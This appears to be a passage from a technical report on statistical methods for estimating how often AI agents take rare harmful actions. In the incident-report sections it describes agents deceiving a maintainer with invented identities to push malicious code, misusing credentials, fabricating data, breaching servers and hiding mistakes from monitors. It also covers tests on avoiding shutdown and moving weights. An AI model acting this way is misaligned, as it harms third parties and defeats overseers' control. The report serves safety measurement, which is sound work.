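The base rate depends on randomness in both situations and outputs, so a precise method for outputs can still leave it very uncertain. The agent described earlier has its risk concentrated in 1,000 of a million situations, each with a 1 in 10 chance of harm. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 situations at random and measures the elicitation probability of each one perfectly. The sample will contain about one risky situation on average, but it could easily contain none or three, so the standard error of the base rate is as large as the base rate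 itself. Running each situation once would give a standard error about three times larger. Measuring outputs perfectly therefore improves precision only as much as running ten times as many situations once each. To do better, the developer has to test risky situations more often than they occur in real use, then reweight the results to correct for this.

### Reference probabilities for checking forecasts

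An accurate estimate of an elicitation probability can serve as a reference probability, which the developer can compare with a forecast without waiting for harms to occur. Suppose a guard model gives an agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm in each of 100 test situations. If those forecasts are right, running each situation once has only about a 1% chance of producing any harm, so the developer would learn almost nothing from the outcomes. With importance sampling, the developer can estimate the probability for each situation and plot the forecasts against these references on base-10 logarithmic axes. Forecasts on the diagonal are correct, and a forecast one unit above or below it is wrong by a factor of ten.

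Wu and Hilton made plots of this kind for their estimation methods and fitted a correction of the form ax^c + b to the estimates x, separately for each method and type of prompt. For small probabilities, ax^c is the same as logistic scaling of the log-odds, and b sets a floor so that no estimate is zero. A developer could correct a guard model's forecasts in the same way, but the fit needs trustworthy reference values, which Wu and Hilton got from billions of runs.

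The plot shows how well the guard model tells situations apart, but it can mislead about calibration, which concerns the average probability in a group of situations with similar forecasts. Suppose all 100 situations have a forecast of 1 in 10,000, but 90 have a reference of 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 have one of 1 in 1,000. Every forecast is wrong by a factor of ten, and nine tenths of them are too high. Yet the average reference is 1.09 in 10,000, so the group is well calibrated. Averaging the logarithms instead would give about 1 in 63,000, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were six times too high.

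Averaging references over many situations also reduces noise, because importance sampling is unbiased and individual errors tend to cancel. This works only if the developer keeps every reference. Leaving out estimates of zero raises the average, and discarding samples with very large weights lowers it. Noise matters more for a single situation, where a reference that may be wrong by a factor of 15 can't show that a forecast is wrong by a factor of 5.

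For some events, ordinary runs give very precise references. To find how often a model writes a certain token, Yang and colleagues did not wait for it to appear. At each step they recorded the probability that the model would write it next, and for each run they calculated

contribution = sum over steps before the token appears of p(token | text so far)

The average contribution equals the probability that the token appears, and every run contributes to the estimate. About a million runs gave a probability of 4 in a billion with a standard error below 1%. Ordinary counting would need about 100 billion runs for a 10% standard error at 1 in a billion. The same method would suit an agent whose harmful action depends on one token, such as a "yes" in response to a tool's prompt to confirm a deletion.

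References could also help train better guard models. ProbGuard's smallest nonzero training target was 6.25%, and importance sampling could supply much smaller targets for at least some situations.

All these references apply to forecasts about what an agent will do in a given situation, not to forecasts for a command it has already written.

### Grader errors, long runs and access

Importance sampling does not reduce a grader's false positives. Reweighting the samples to match the real model also reweights the grader's mistakes, so the estimate tends towards the share of the real model's outputs that the grader would flag. With the grader from the earlier example, the estimate would still be about 11 times too high.

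In practice, the error comes from a few grading mistakes that each change the estimate a lot. The altered model in the worked example does harm in a fifth of its runs, so it produces harmless outputs somewhat less often than the real model does. These outputs therefore have an average weight of 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one of them among 1,000 samples, it adds 0.00125 to the estimate on average, more than 12 times the true probability. The surprising sample with a weight of 0.5 could be such a mistake, or it could be the first sign of a missed route. Only a few flagged samples will have such large weights, so people can check all of them by hand. Angell and colleagues also point out that a capable misaligned model might do harm that the grader does not recognise, which would make the estimate too low.

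Importance sampling is harder for long runs. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences build up. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1/1.1, independently of the others. After 50 tokens, the effective sample size is about 64% of the number of samples. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 1/8,000 of the number of samples. An agent can easily write more than 1,000 tokens in a task, especially if it reasons before acting.

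The experiments with altered models stay well short of this. Yang and colleagues used at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not reason first. Angell and colleagues also give a formula for conversations with several turns, in which a simulated user responds to the model. The probability of the user's words is the same whichever model is running, so it cancels from the weight. The probability of the output of an agent's tools cancels for the same reason, but every token the agent writes still affects the weight.

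A developer can shorten the product by altering the model for only part of the run. If the test starts from a saved state just before the agent chooses a risky command, the weight covers only the reasoning and the command that follow. This gives the probability of harm from that state. To get the probability for the whole task, the developer must also estimate how often the agent reaches such states, which may be common enough to count directly.

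The method also requires access that outsiders often lack. To calculate an importance weight, the developer needs the probability of the same output under both models, with the sampling settings that the agent uses in practice. Building the altered model usually requires the original model's parameters as well. A company has this access to its own models, but an outside evaluator can't apply the method through an interface that returns only text.

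It is also unclear how well the results carry over to larger models. For 10-token outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Yang and colleagues needed about 350 samples on GPT-2 Small and 1,450 on Gemma-2 to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. They suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may partly explain the difference. Both models are tiny by current standards, and none of the language-model experiments described here measured harmful actions by an agent with tools. A developer who wants to use importance sampling for this should first test it on harms that occur about once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, 100,000 ordinary runs would contain about 100 harms, enough to check whether the estimate is roughly right.

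## Extrapolating from near misses

Logs that contain no harmful actions usually contain near misses, events in which some of the steps leading to harm occurred but the harm did not. Near misses are more common than harms, so a team can measure their rate much more precisely. It is harder to estimate how often a near miss would have led to harm.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Suppose an agent's repositories have a rule that refuses to delete shared branches, and the rule refuses 400 commands per million actions. A team picks 40 of these commands at random and replays each one in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the repository, with the rule switched off. In 38 replays the deleted work also exists somewhere else, and in 2 it is lost for good. The estimated rate of harmful commands is

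P(near miss) × P(harm | near miss) = 400 / 1,000,000 × 2 / 40 = 1 in 50,000

Under the earlier definition, these commands count as harmful actions even though the rule stopped them. The team would have to label about 100,000 random actions to find two of them.

The estimate still depends on only two harms. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 40 runs from 0.6% to 17%, so the rate of harm could be anywhere from 1 in 410,000 to 1 in 15,000. The count of near misses adds little uncertainty, since 400 events give a margin of error of only about 10%. If the team replayed 300 commands and found 15 harms, the range would shrink to between 1 in 89,000 and 1 in 31,000.

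A longer chain works the same way. If the team estimates each step independently, the relative error of the product is roughly

(standard error / estimate)² = sum over steps of (1 − p) / h

where p is the probability of a step and h is the number of times it occurred in the data. Here the near misses contribute 0.0025 and the replays 0.475, so more than 99% of the variance comes from the replays. Extra work should go into the step with the fewest occurrences. The team also has to choose the replayed commands at random instead of picking the most alarming ones.

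The product leaves out any harm that involves no near miss:

P(harm) = P(near miss) × P(harm | near miss) + P(harm without a near miss)

If the agent destroys a branch with a command that the rule doesn't cover, the log will contain no refusal. When the near misses are actions that a guard model blocked, the team can use the guard model's sensitivity to estimate how many harmful actions it missed. Suppose the 20 harmful commands per million are the ones a guard model blocked, and its sensitivity is 83%, the figure Anthropic measured for Claude Code. The total would then be about 24 per million, including about 4 that the guard model didn't block.

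### Multilevel splitting

A team that can run the model itself can choose the intermediate steps so that none of them is rare. Multilevel splitting does this with a score s that measures how close a sample is to the event of interest, which occurs when s reaches a value τ. With intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on, the probability is a product:

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ last level)

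Suppose the team starts with 1,000 samples and sets the first level so that 100 score above it. The team discards the other 900 and replaces them with copies of the 100. It then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that would put a copy below the level, until they differ from their originals. The team sets the next level from the new scores and repeats these steps.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of five rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The formula above gives a standard error of about 21% of the estimate, provided the copies have become nearly independent. This method takes 5,000 samples, plus the computing needed to change the copies. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million samples for the same precision.

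Text is awkward to change in small steps, so *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, applies the method to a model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. The score is the margin between the chosen token and the next most likely one, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. The method first fits a probability distribution to the internal activity that ordinary prompts produce, then uses it to guide the random changes.

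Parulekar and Liu tested this on Wu and Hilton's task, with the same small models and range of probabilities. Importance sampling over prompts often found no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The best earlier method based on internal activity tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased than that method, but its errors varied more from token to token.

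Some of the estimates from splitting were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute mainly to a fitted distribution with the wrong shape in its tails. The sampler may also reach internal states that no real text would produce. Splitting avoids waiting for rare events, but its estimates still depend on an assumption about the distribution of unusual states.

For an agent, the score could be a guard model's estimate of risk partway through a run. This would help only if runs that end in harm look riskier than others before the harm occurs. If an agent issues a destructive command with no warning, the run never reaches an intermediate risk level at which to select it.

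### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

A prompt can be a near miss too. One that leads to harm once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly be harmless in a single attempt, but it is still much riskier than one that leads to harm once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this rate the prompt's elicitation probability, and they use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

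They use extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, and apply it to a score calculated from each elicitation probability p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. It is about −3.0 for a probability of 1 in a billion, −2.2 for 1 in 10,000 and 0.4 for 1 in 2. In a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance that a score exceeds x is

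S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), with ε = e^(−(x − μ) / β)

For high scores ε is small, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking the logarithm then gives a straight line:

ln S(x) ≈ −x / β + μ / β = ax + b

Let Q(n) be the score that 1 prompt in n exceeds. Since S(Q(n)) = 1 / n,

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and the corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))). Substituting the first expression into the second shows that −ln p is proportional to n^(1/a). The slope a is negative, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p by the same factor.

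For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the single riskiest has one of 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds:

| Prompts | Base-10 logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
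| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The last two rows are forecasts. If the riskiest test prompt had a probability of 1 in 30,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 310. A threefold change in one measurement would change the forecast fivefold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores so that it depends less on any one of them, but they acknowledge that the forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

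The argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy between training a language model and searching more prompts for the riskiest one, since both are kinds of optimisation. As developers train language models for longer, the logarithm of the average error tends to fall along a straight line. This makes a straight line plausible for the prompt search too, but only tests can show whether it holds.

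### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics and had a model write 100,000 requests about each. They then used token probabilities to calculate, without repeated sampling, how likely each of four Claude models was to answer each request with a particular harmful sentence. They used the results for 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

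The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The comparison forecast came from a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it to the extremes. It was too low 72% of the time, presumably because ordinary requests determine the curve's shape and provide little information about the riskiest ones.

They also forecast the share of requests above a set probability and the chance of at least one harmful answer. For the latter, they drew elicitation probabilities at random, using the test results for ordinary requests and the fitted line for the extremes, then calculated the chance that at least one request would produce the sentence. The table converts their average errors on the logarithmic scale into typical multiplicative errors:

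| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |

If the typical error of 47 and the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten come from the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 2,500. A developer who uses this method can therefore expect occasional errors far larger than a factor of ten. In forecasts for 10,000 requests, increasing the number of test requests from 100 to 1,000 reduced the typical error from about 140 to 19.

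In the experiment closest to agent behaviour, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights or important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were typically off by only 15%. However, many of these probabilities were large, and a forecast and a true value that are both above 50% can't differ by more than a factor of 2.

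It was harder to forecast the share of system prompts that would make a misaligned answer more likely than not. When no test prompt had done so, the straight-line fit was typically off by a factor of 11 and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 13,000. Choosing an answer also differs from taking an action, and Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently on open-ended tasks.

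None of these forecasts covered more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the prompts in the forecast. The method could miss a risk confined to a few unusual situations. In the earlier example with 1,000 risky situations in a million, a test of 1,000 random situations has a 37% chance of including no risky ones, which would leave nothing to extrapolate from.

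Angell and colleagues also draw on extreme value theory, but they start from their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any harmful answer instead of one particular sentence. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

They had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the results for the rest. The forecasts agreed well with the measurements. But they took F directly from the test results without fitting a tail, so the forecast is zero for any τ above the highest test value. The forecasting task was also fairly easy, because the rewordings to be forecast were little more than twice as many as those used to make the forecast, and nearly every request must have had rewordings in both groups.

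The Phi-4 request with an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000 when reworded, so a test that includes only one wording of each request could miss most of the risk. Combining the probabilities that Angell and colleagues measured with the line that Jones and colleagues fit would allow forecasts for prompts riskier than any in the test.

### Evidence from roads and nuclear plants

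Road engineers have been extrapolating from near misses for longer. When two vehicles' paths cross, they measure the time gap between the first vehicle leaving the shared space and the second entering it. Older methods predicted crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, instead fitted an extreme value distribution to the shortest gaps at signalised intersections and calculated the chance of a gap of zero or less, which means a collision.

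Their estimates showed a promising relationship with recorded crashes, but were imprecise when the observation period was short. In a later test, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied the theory to near-collisions in ordinary driving and found that the conclusions depended heavily on how they measured closeness. A team that ranks an agent's near misses by a risk score has the same problem, and has no natural equivalent of a gap in seconds. It would be sensible to repeat the extrapolation with a second score to see whether the answer changes.

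The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a version of the conditional-probability chain. Since 1979, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has used models of nuclear plants to estimate, for events such as the failure of a backup system, the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The estimate was about 6 in 1,000 for the Davis-Besse plant, where inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel.

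Adding up these probabilities gives a rough index of how many accidents to expect, even in years with none. The Commission can calculate a rate because operators must report specified kinds of events and it knows how many reactors are running. It also has detailed models of how plants fail. Agent developers generally lack both advantages, and have to use sandbox replays instead of such models.

### When near misses and harms have different causes

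All these methods assume that harms arise in the same way as near misses and differ only in how far they go. People in workplace safety have long argued about this assumption. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Many companies took this to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele replied that Heinrich's original records were no longer available to check and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

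The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, supports the critics. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had treated its record on personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but the number of slips and falls at a refinery is weak evidence about whether a tank will overflow.

Assuming a fixed ratio of harms to near misses can also produce wrong estimates for an agent. Suppose that 360 of the 400 refused commands per million would have deleted branches whose contents exist elsewhere. The other 40 would have overwritten a project's history, 20 of them with permanent loss, and these 20 are the only harms. If the developer trains the agent to stop issuing the first kind of command, near misses fall by 90% but the number of harms stays the same. A developer who still assumes that 5% of near misses are harmful would estimate 2 harms per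 million instead of 20.

Replaying a fresh random sample after every change to the agent, or making a separate estimate for each kind of near miss, would reveal this. Neither method helps with harms that never appear as near misses. Claude Code's guard model fails mostly by wrongly inferring consent, so the actions it blocks will underrepresent such misunderstandings. These may be the main cause of the harms that get through.

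### Incident reports without a representative denominator

To turn published incidents into a rate, a team needs to know how many comparable runs had no incident and whether those runs resemble ordinary use.

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The gravest case involved an open-source project: an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into it and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real-world harm, so they were near misses.

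| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall share is 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval would be 4% to 15% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than this interval, and the difference between the models is also less certain than it looks. If each run had involved 1,000 actions, the rate per action would be about 1 in 6,400.

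Even a precise share would apply only to this test. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. The mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with correct instructions did the same. But AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

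The 8.2% is the elicitation probability for one kind of situation, but the earlier base-rate formula also needs the share of real use that such situations make up. If 1 in 1,000 real tasks were like this test, such a run would occur about once in 12,000 tasks, and if 1 in a million were, about once in 12 million. The 122 runs provide no evidence about which share is closer to the truth.

They also can't tell us how likely an unauthorised action is to cause harm, which is the last step of the chain. Ten independent runs without harm would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of harm of up to 26% per run, and these runs were linked, so they are weaker evidence. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

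OpenAI's disclosures provide even less basis for a rate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for publishing such cases, along with six reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one in which a model that had to find earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. OpenAI warned that the six reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

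The number of reports also depends on what a company chooses to disclose. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. It had not disclosed that its agents took over a dormant German wiki, because it did not consider this a security incident. If OpenAI publishes twelve reports next year, the increase could come from worse behaviour, more use, better monitoring or broader disclosure rules.

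One of the six reports does include a rate. *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, gives the share of monitored work summaries in which a model wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour. It was 2.15% in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% in that of GPT-6 Astra, a ratio of about 8. Even this ratio depends on the monitor's errors. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of summaries in both cases, the true ratio would be about 28 rather than 8. Both rates also come from training, so they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

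Near misses preceded OpenAI's most serious disclosed incident. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. The company later concluded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

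These warnings show that near misses can come before harm, but estimating a probability from them requires knowing how many similar signals led to nothing. One serious incident after five such signals would suggest a risk of 20% per signal, and one after a thousand would suggest 0.1%. Investigators look for the signals that preceded a disaster and have little reason to count those that led to nothing.

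Lists of incidents can also miss the most dangerous cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal. Twenty-five of the listed incidents involve both, but the agent didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of them. An agent that did either successfully would be much less likely to appear on the list, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they don't occur. The list is more useful for deciding which kinds of near miss a team should count in its own logs, where the team knows the total number of actions.

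## How many observed harms a calibration check needs

A team that knows how many actions its agent took can compare the number of harms it forecast with the number it finds. How much the team learns depends on the number of harms it finds and hardly at all on the number of actions. Ten harms among 10,000 actions and ten among 10 million give very different rates, but both are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

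Counts of rare, independent events closely follow the Poisson distribution. If the forecasts for all the actions are right and add up to λ, the probability of finding exactly k harms is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If every forecast probability is small, the standard deviation of the number of harms is √λ, where λ is the expected number. This holds even when the forecasts differ from action to action. With 100 expected harms, the count will usually fall between 80 and 120. With one expected harm, a count of zero or three would not be unusual.

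### Rejecting a wrong forecast

Suppose the forecast is 1 in 10,000 for every action. The team decides in advance which counts would make it reject the forecast, so that it would reject a correct one at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance that it rejects a forecast that is in fact wrong. The table uses exact Poisson probabilities to find the smallest number of actions that gives a power of at least 80%, rounded up to the next thousand:

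| True rate | Actions needed | Harms expected if the forecast is right | Harms expected at the true rate | Reject the forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | 3,000 | 0.3 | 3 | 2 or more harms |
| Twice as high | 91,000 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 15 or more harms |
| Half as high | 195,000 | 19.5 | 9.8 | 12 or fewer harms |
| A tenth as high | 48,000 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 1 harm or none |

Forecasts that are too low are easier to detect than forecasts that are too high, which is convenient because they are also more dangerous. If the true rate is twice the forecast, 91,000 actions produce about nine more harms than expected. If it is half the forecast, they produce only 4.5 fewer, while the standard deviation of the forecast count is 3. For a true rate of r times the forecast, an approximate formula is

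expected harms needed = [(1.64 + 0.84√r) / (r − 1)]²

where the expected harms are those under the forecast. This gives about 8 for r = 2 and 20 for r = ½, close to the exact values, but it is too rough when only a few harms are involved. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also combines the Poisson approximation with a power analysis to plan tests of AI systems, and considers a true failure rate of half the permitted one.

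The formula does not include the forecast rate, so a forecast of 1 in 100,000 needs ten times as many actions as the table shows. For a much higher rate, *KinyaMed* (2026) plans a medical test set to show that a system mislabels critical cases as routine less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 0.5%, this takes 2,470 cases, or about 25 expected mislabeled cases at the 1% limit. The calculation is two-sided, so it splits the 5% between errors in the two directions. A two-sided test of the 1 in 10,000 forecast also needs about 25 expected harms when the true rate is half the forecast, but that takes 248,000 actions.

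Adding a few actions can reduce the power, because the cut-off has to be a whole number of harms. At 93,000 actions, the cut-off for detecting a doubled rate rises from 15 harms to 16, and the power falls to 76%. The power stays above 80% only once the sample reaches about 102,000 actions. *KinyaMed* guards against this by also requiring enough power at the next nine sample sizes, but a team testing for rare harm would have to check far more than nine.

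### What small counts can rule out

If the forecast of 1 in 10,000 is right, there is a 37% chance of finding no harm in 10,000 actions. If the true rate is half as high, the chance is 61%. Finding no harm therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.65. A team that initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower one a probability of 62% after this result. The team would need about 30,000 actions without harm to reject the forecast at the 5% level.

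*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond to tool failures that occur at set rates. In a first analysis, the three lowest rates produced no failures in any of 90 groups of trials because the groups were too small. On a graph of the pooled results, these zeros would look the same as an effect that disappears when failures are rare, so researchers could easily misread them. The study recommends checking the number of failures in each group before interpreting the graph.

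Some standard methods also report no uncertainty when an event never occurs in the data. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), an automatic scheduler failed all 256 tasks of one kind, although its exact chance of success on each was 1 in 70 (1.43%). The probability of such a run is about 2.5%. A bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the observed data, gave an interval of zero width because resampling cannot produce a success that the data do not contain. A Wilson interval, calculated from the number of successes and the number of trials, extended to 1.48%, just high enough to include the true chance.

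Exact Poisson intervals avoid this problem. The last column assumes that the harms came from 100,000 actions:

| Harms found | 95% interval for the expected number | Corresponding rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | Below 1 in 27,000 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1 in 162,000 to 1 in 11,400 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 1 in 20,900 to 1 in 5,400 |

A forecast of 1 in 10,000 implies an average of ten harms in 100,000 actions, so a count of three or fewer would contradict it. A count of ten would still be consistent with a true rate half as high or almost twice as high. A team that finds no harm and only wants an upper limit for the expected number of harms can use 3.0 instead of 3.7. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such one-sided limits to papers from 1934 and 1983.

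*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a real example at about this rate, in which direct sampling of one fine-tuned model produced 8 failures in 100,000 runs. The exact confidence interval is 3.5 to 15.8 failures per 100,000 runs, so even with this many runs, the upper bound is more than four times the lower.

### What 100 or 200 harms buy

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a model's predicted risks hold for new patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from the records of more than two million British patients. They recommend at least 100 events, such as heart attacks, and ideally 200 or more. With ten or fewer events, they could hardly assess calibration.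 They criticise a study that reported perfect discrimination from one event, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

According to Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, an earlier group based the figure of 100 on a test with 80% power at the 5% level, for example to detect a change of 0.1 in a measure of discrimination. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a minimum of 200 events and 200 non-events for a calibration curve, which compares forecasts with frequencies across the whole range of risk. For agents, only the 200 events are hard to collect.

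For overall calibration, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give the standard error of the logarithm of observed harms divided by expected harms. With O observed harms and a base rate π, it is

√[(1 − π) / O]

which is almost exactly 1 / √O when harm is rare. The 95% margin of error on the ratio is then a factor of 1.22 with 100 harms and 1.15 with 200. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, those counts take one and two million actions. A margin of 1.1 takes about 420 harms, or 4.2 million actions, but a margin of 2 takes only eight harms, or 80,000 actions. A team that only needs the right order of magnitude can therefore manage with far fewer than 100.

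Checking whether the forecasts are spread out correctly is usually harder. The calibration slope measures how much the actual log-odds of harm rise when the forecast log-odds rise by one. The ideal value is 1, and a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.46 wide on average with 100 events and 0.33 with 200. With 100 events, an interval of average width centered on 1 would run from 0.77 to 1.23. If a guard model's forecasts for two actions differed by a factor of 100, slopes in that range would mean the real difference in risk could be anywhere from about 35-fold to 290-fold.

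The precision also depends on how widely the forecasts vary. When harm is rare, Riley and colleagues' formula for the standard error of the slope simplifies to about

1 / (σ√O)

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast log-odds among harmful actions, in natural logarithms. If σ is 2, which means that forecasts for harmful actions typically differ by large factors, 100 harms give a margin of about 0.1 on either side of the slope. If σ is 0.2, the margin is about 1, and the check is almost worthless.

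Newer guidance therefore replaces the fixed numbers with a calculation for each model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which researchers specify the expected event rate, the distribution of forecasts, the model's expected performance and the precision they want. They then calculate the sample size needed for each performance measure and use the largest. For a model of heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%, the calculation in the 2021 paper required 9,835 patients and 177 events, mainly to estimate the calibration slope. If 1 in 10,000 agent actions caused harm, collecting 177 harms would take about 1.8 million actions.

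A calibration check can miss errors in the highest predicted probabilities even when it includes many events. One of the models that Collins and colleagues tested overestimated risk for the patients with the highest predicted risks, and samples with 1,000 events did not fully reveal the error.

A planned sample can also turn out less informative than expected. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes how to choose a sample size that gives, for example, a 90% chance of reaching the desired precision, accounting for researchers' uncertainty about the model. At a known base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million actions contain at least 100 harms only about half the time, and raising that chance to 90% takes 1.13 million actions. If the base rate could be half as high, the team might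 need more than twice as many actions. It may be simpler to keep labelling actions until a preset number of harms turns up.

### How rare a new behaviour an audit can find

The same arithmetic sets a limit on audits for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to forecast. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 sampled turns from GPT-5.4's use in ChatGPT. They assumed that their audit would recognise any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any type above the detection threshold, which allows 0.5% for each of the ten. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

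P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 turns) = 0.05 / 10

A Poisson count with an expected value of about 20 has a 0.5% probability of falling below ten. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of 2.9 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000.

The expected number of occurrences has to be well above ten because a type expected to occur ten times has a 46% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Allowing for ten types instead of one raises the threshold only from 2.2 to 2.9 per 100,000. Requiring ten occurrences matters more, since the threshold would be about 0.8 per 100,000 if the audit could recognise a new type from a single occurrence.

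The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. Under these assumptions, that is good evidence against a new type with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would have appeared about 70 times, but weak evidence against one with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which would have reached ten occurrences only 17% of the time. The assumption of perfect recognition is largely untested. The evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common, before an earlier model was released.

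### Harms from the same user or task

All these calculations assume that harms occur independently. If 100 harms come in bursts of five, as in the earlier example of an agent that misreads an instruction, the team has only 20 independent events. The margin of error on the rate grows from a factor of 1.22 to 1.55. The team also needs five times as many actions for the same power, so detecting a rate twice as high as forecast would take 455,000 actions instead of 91,000.

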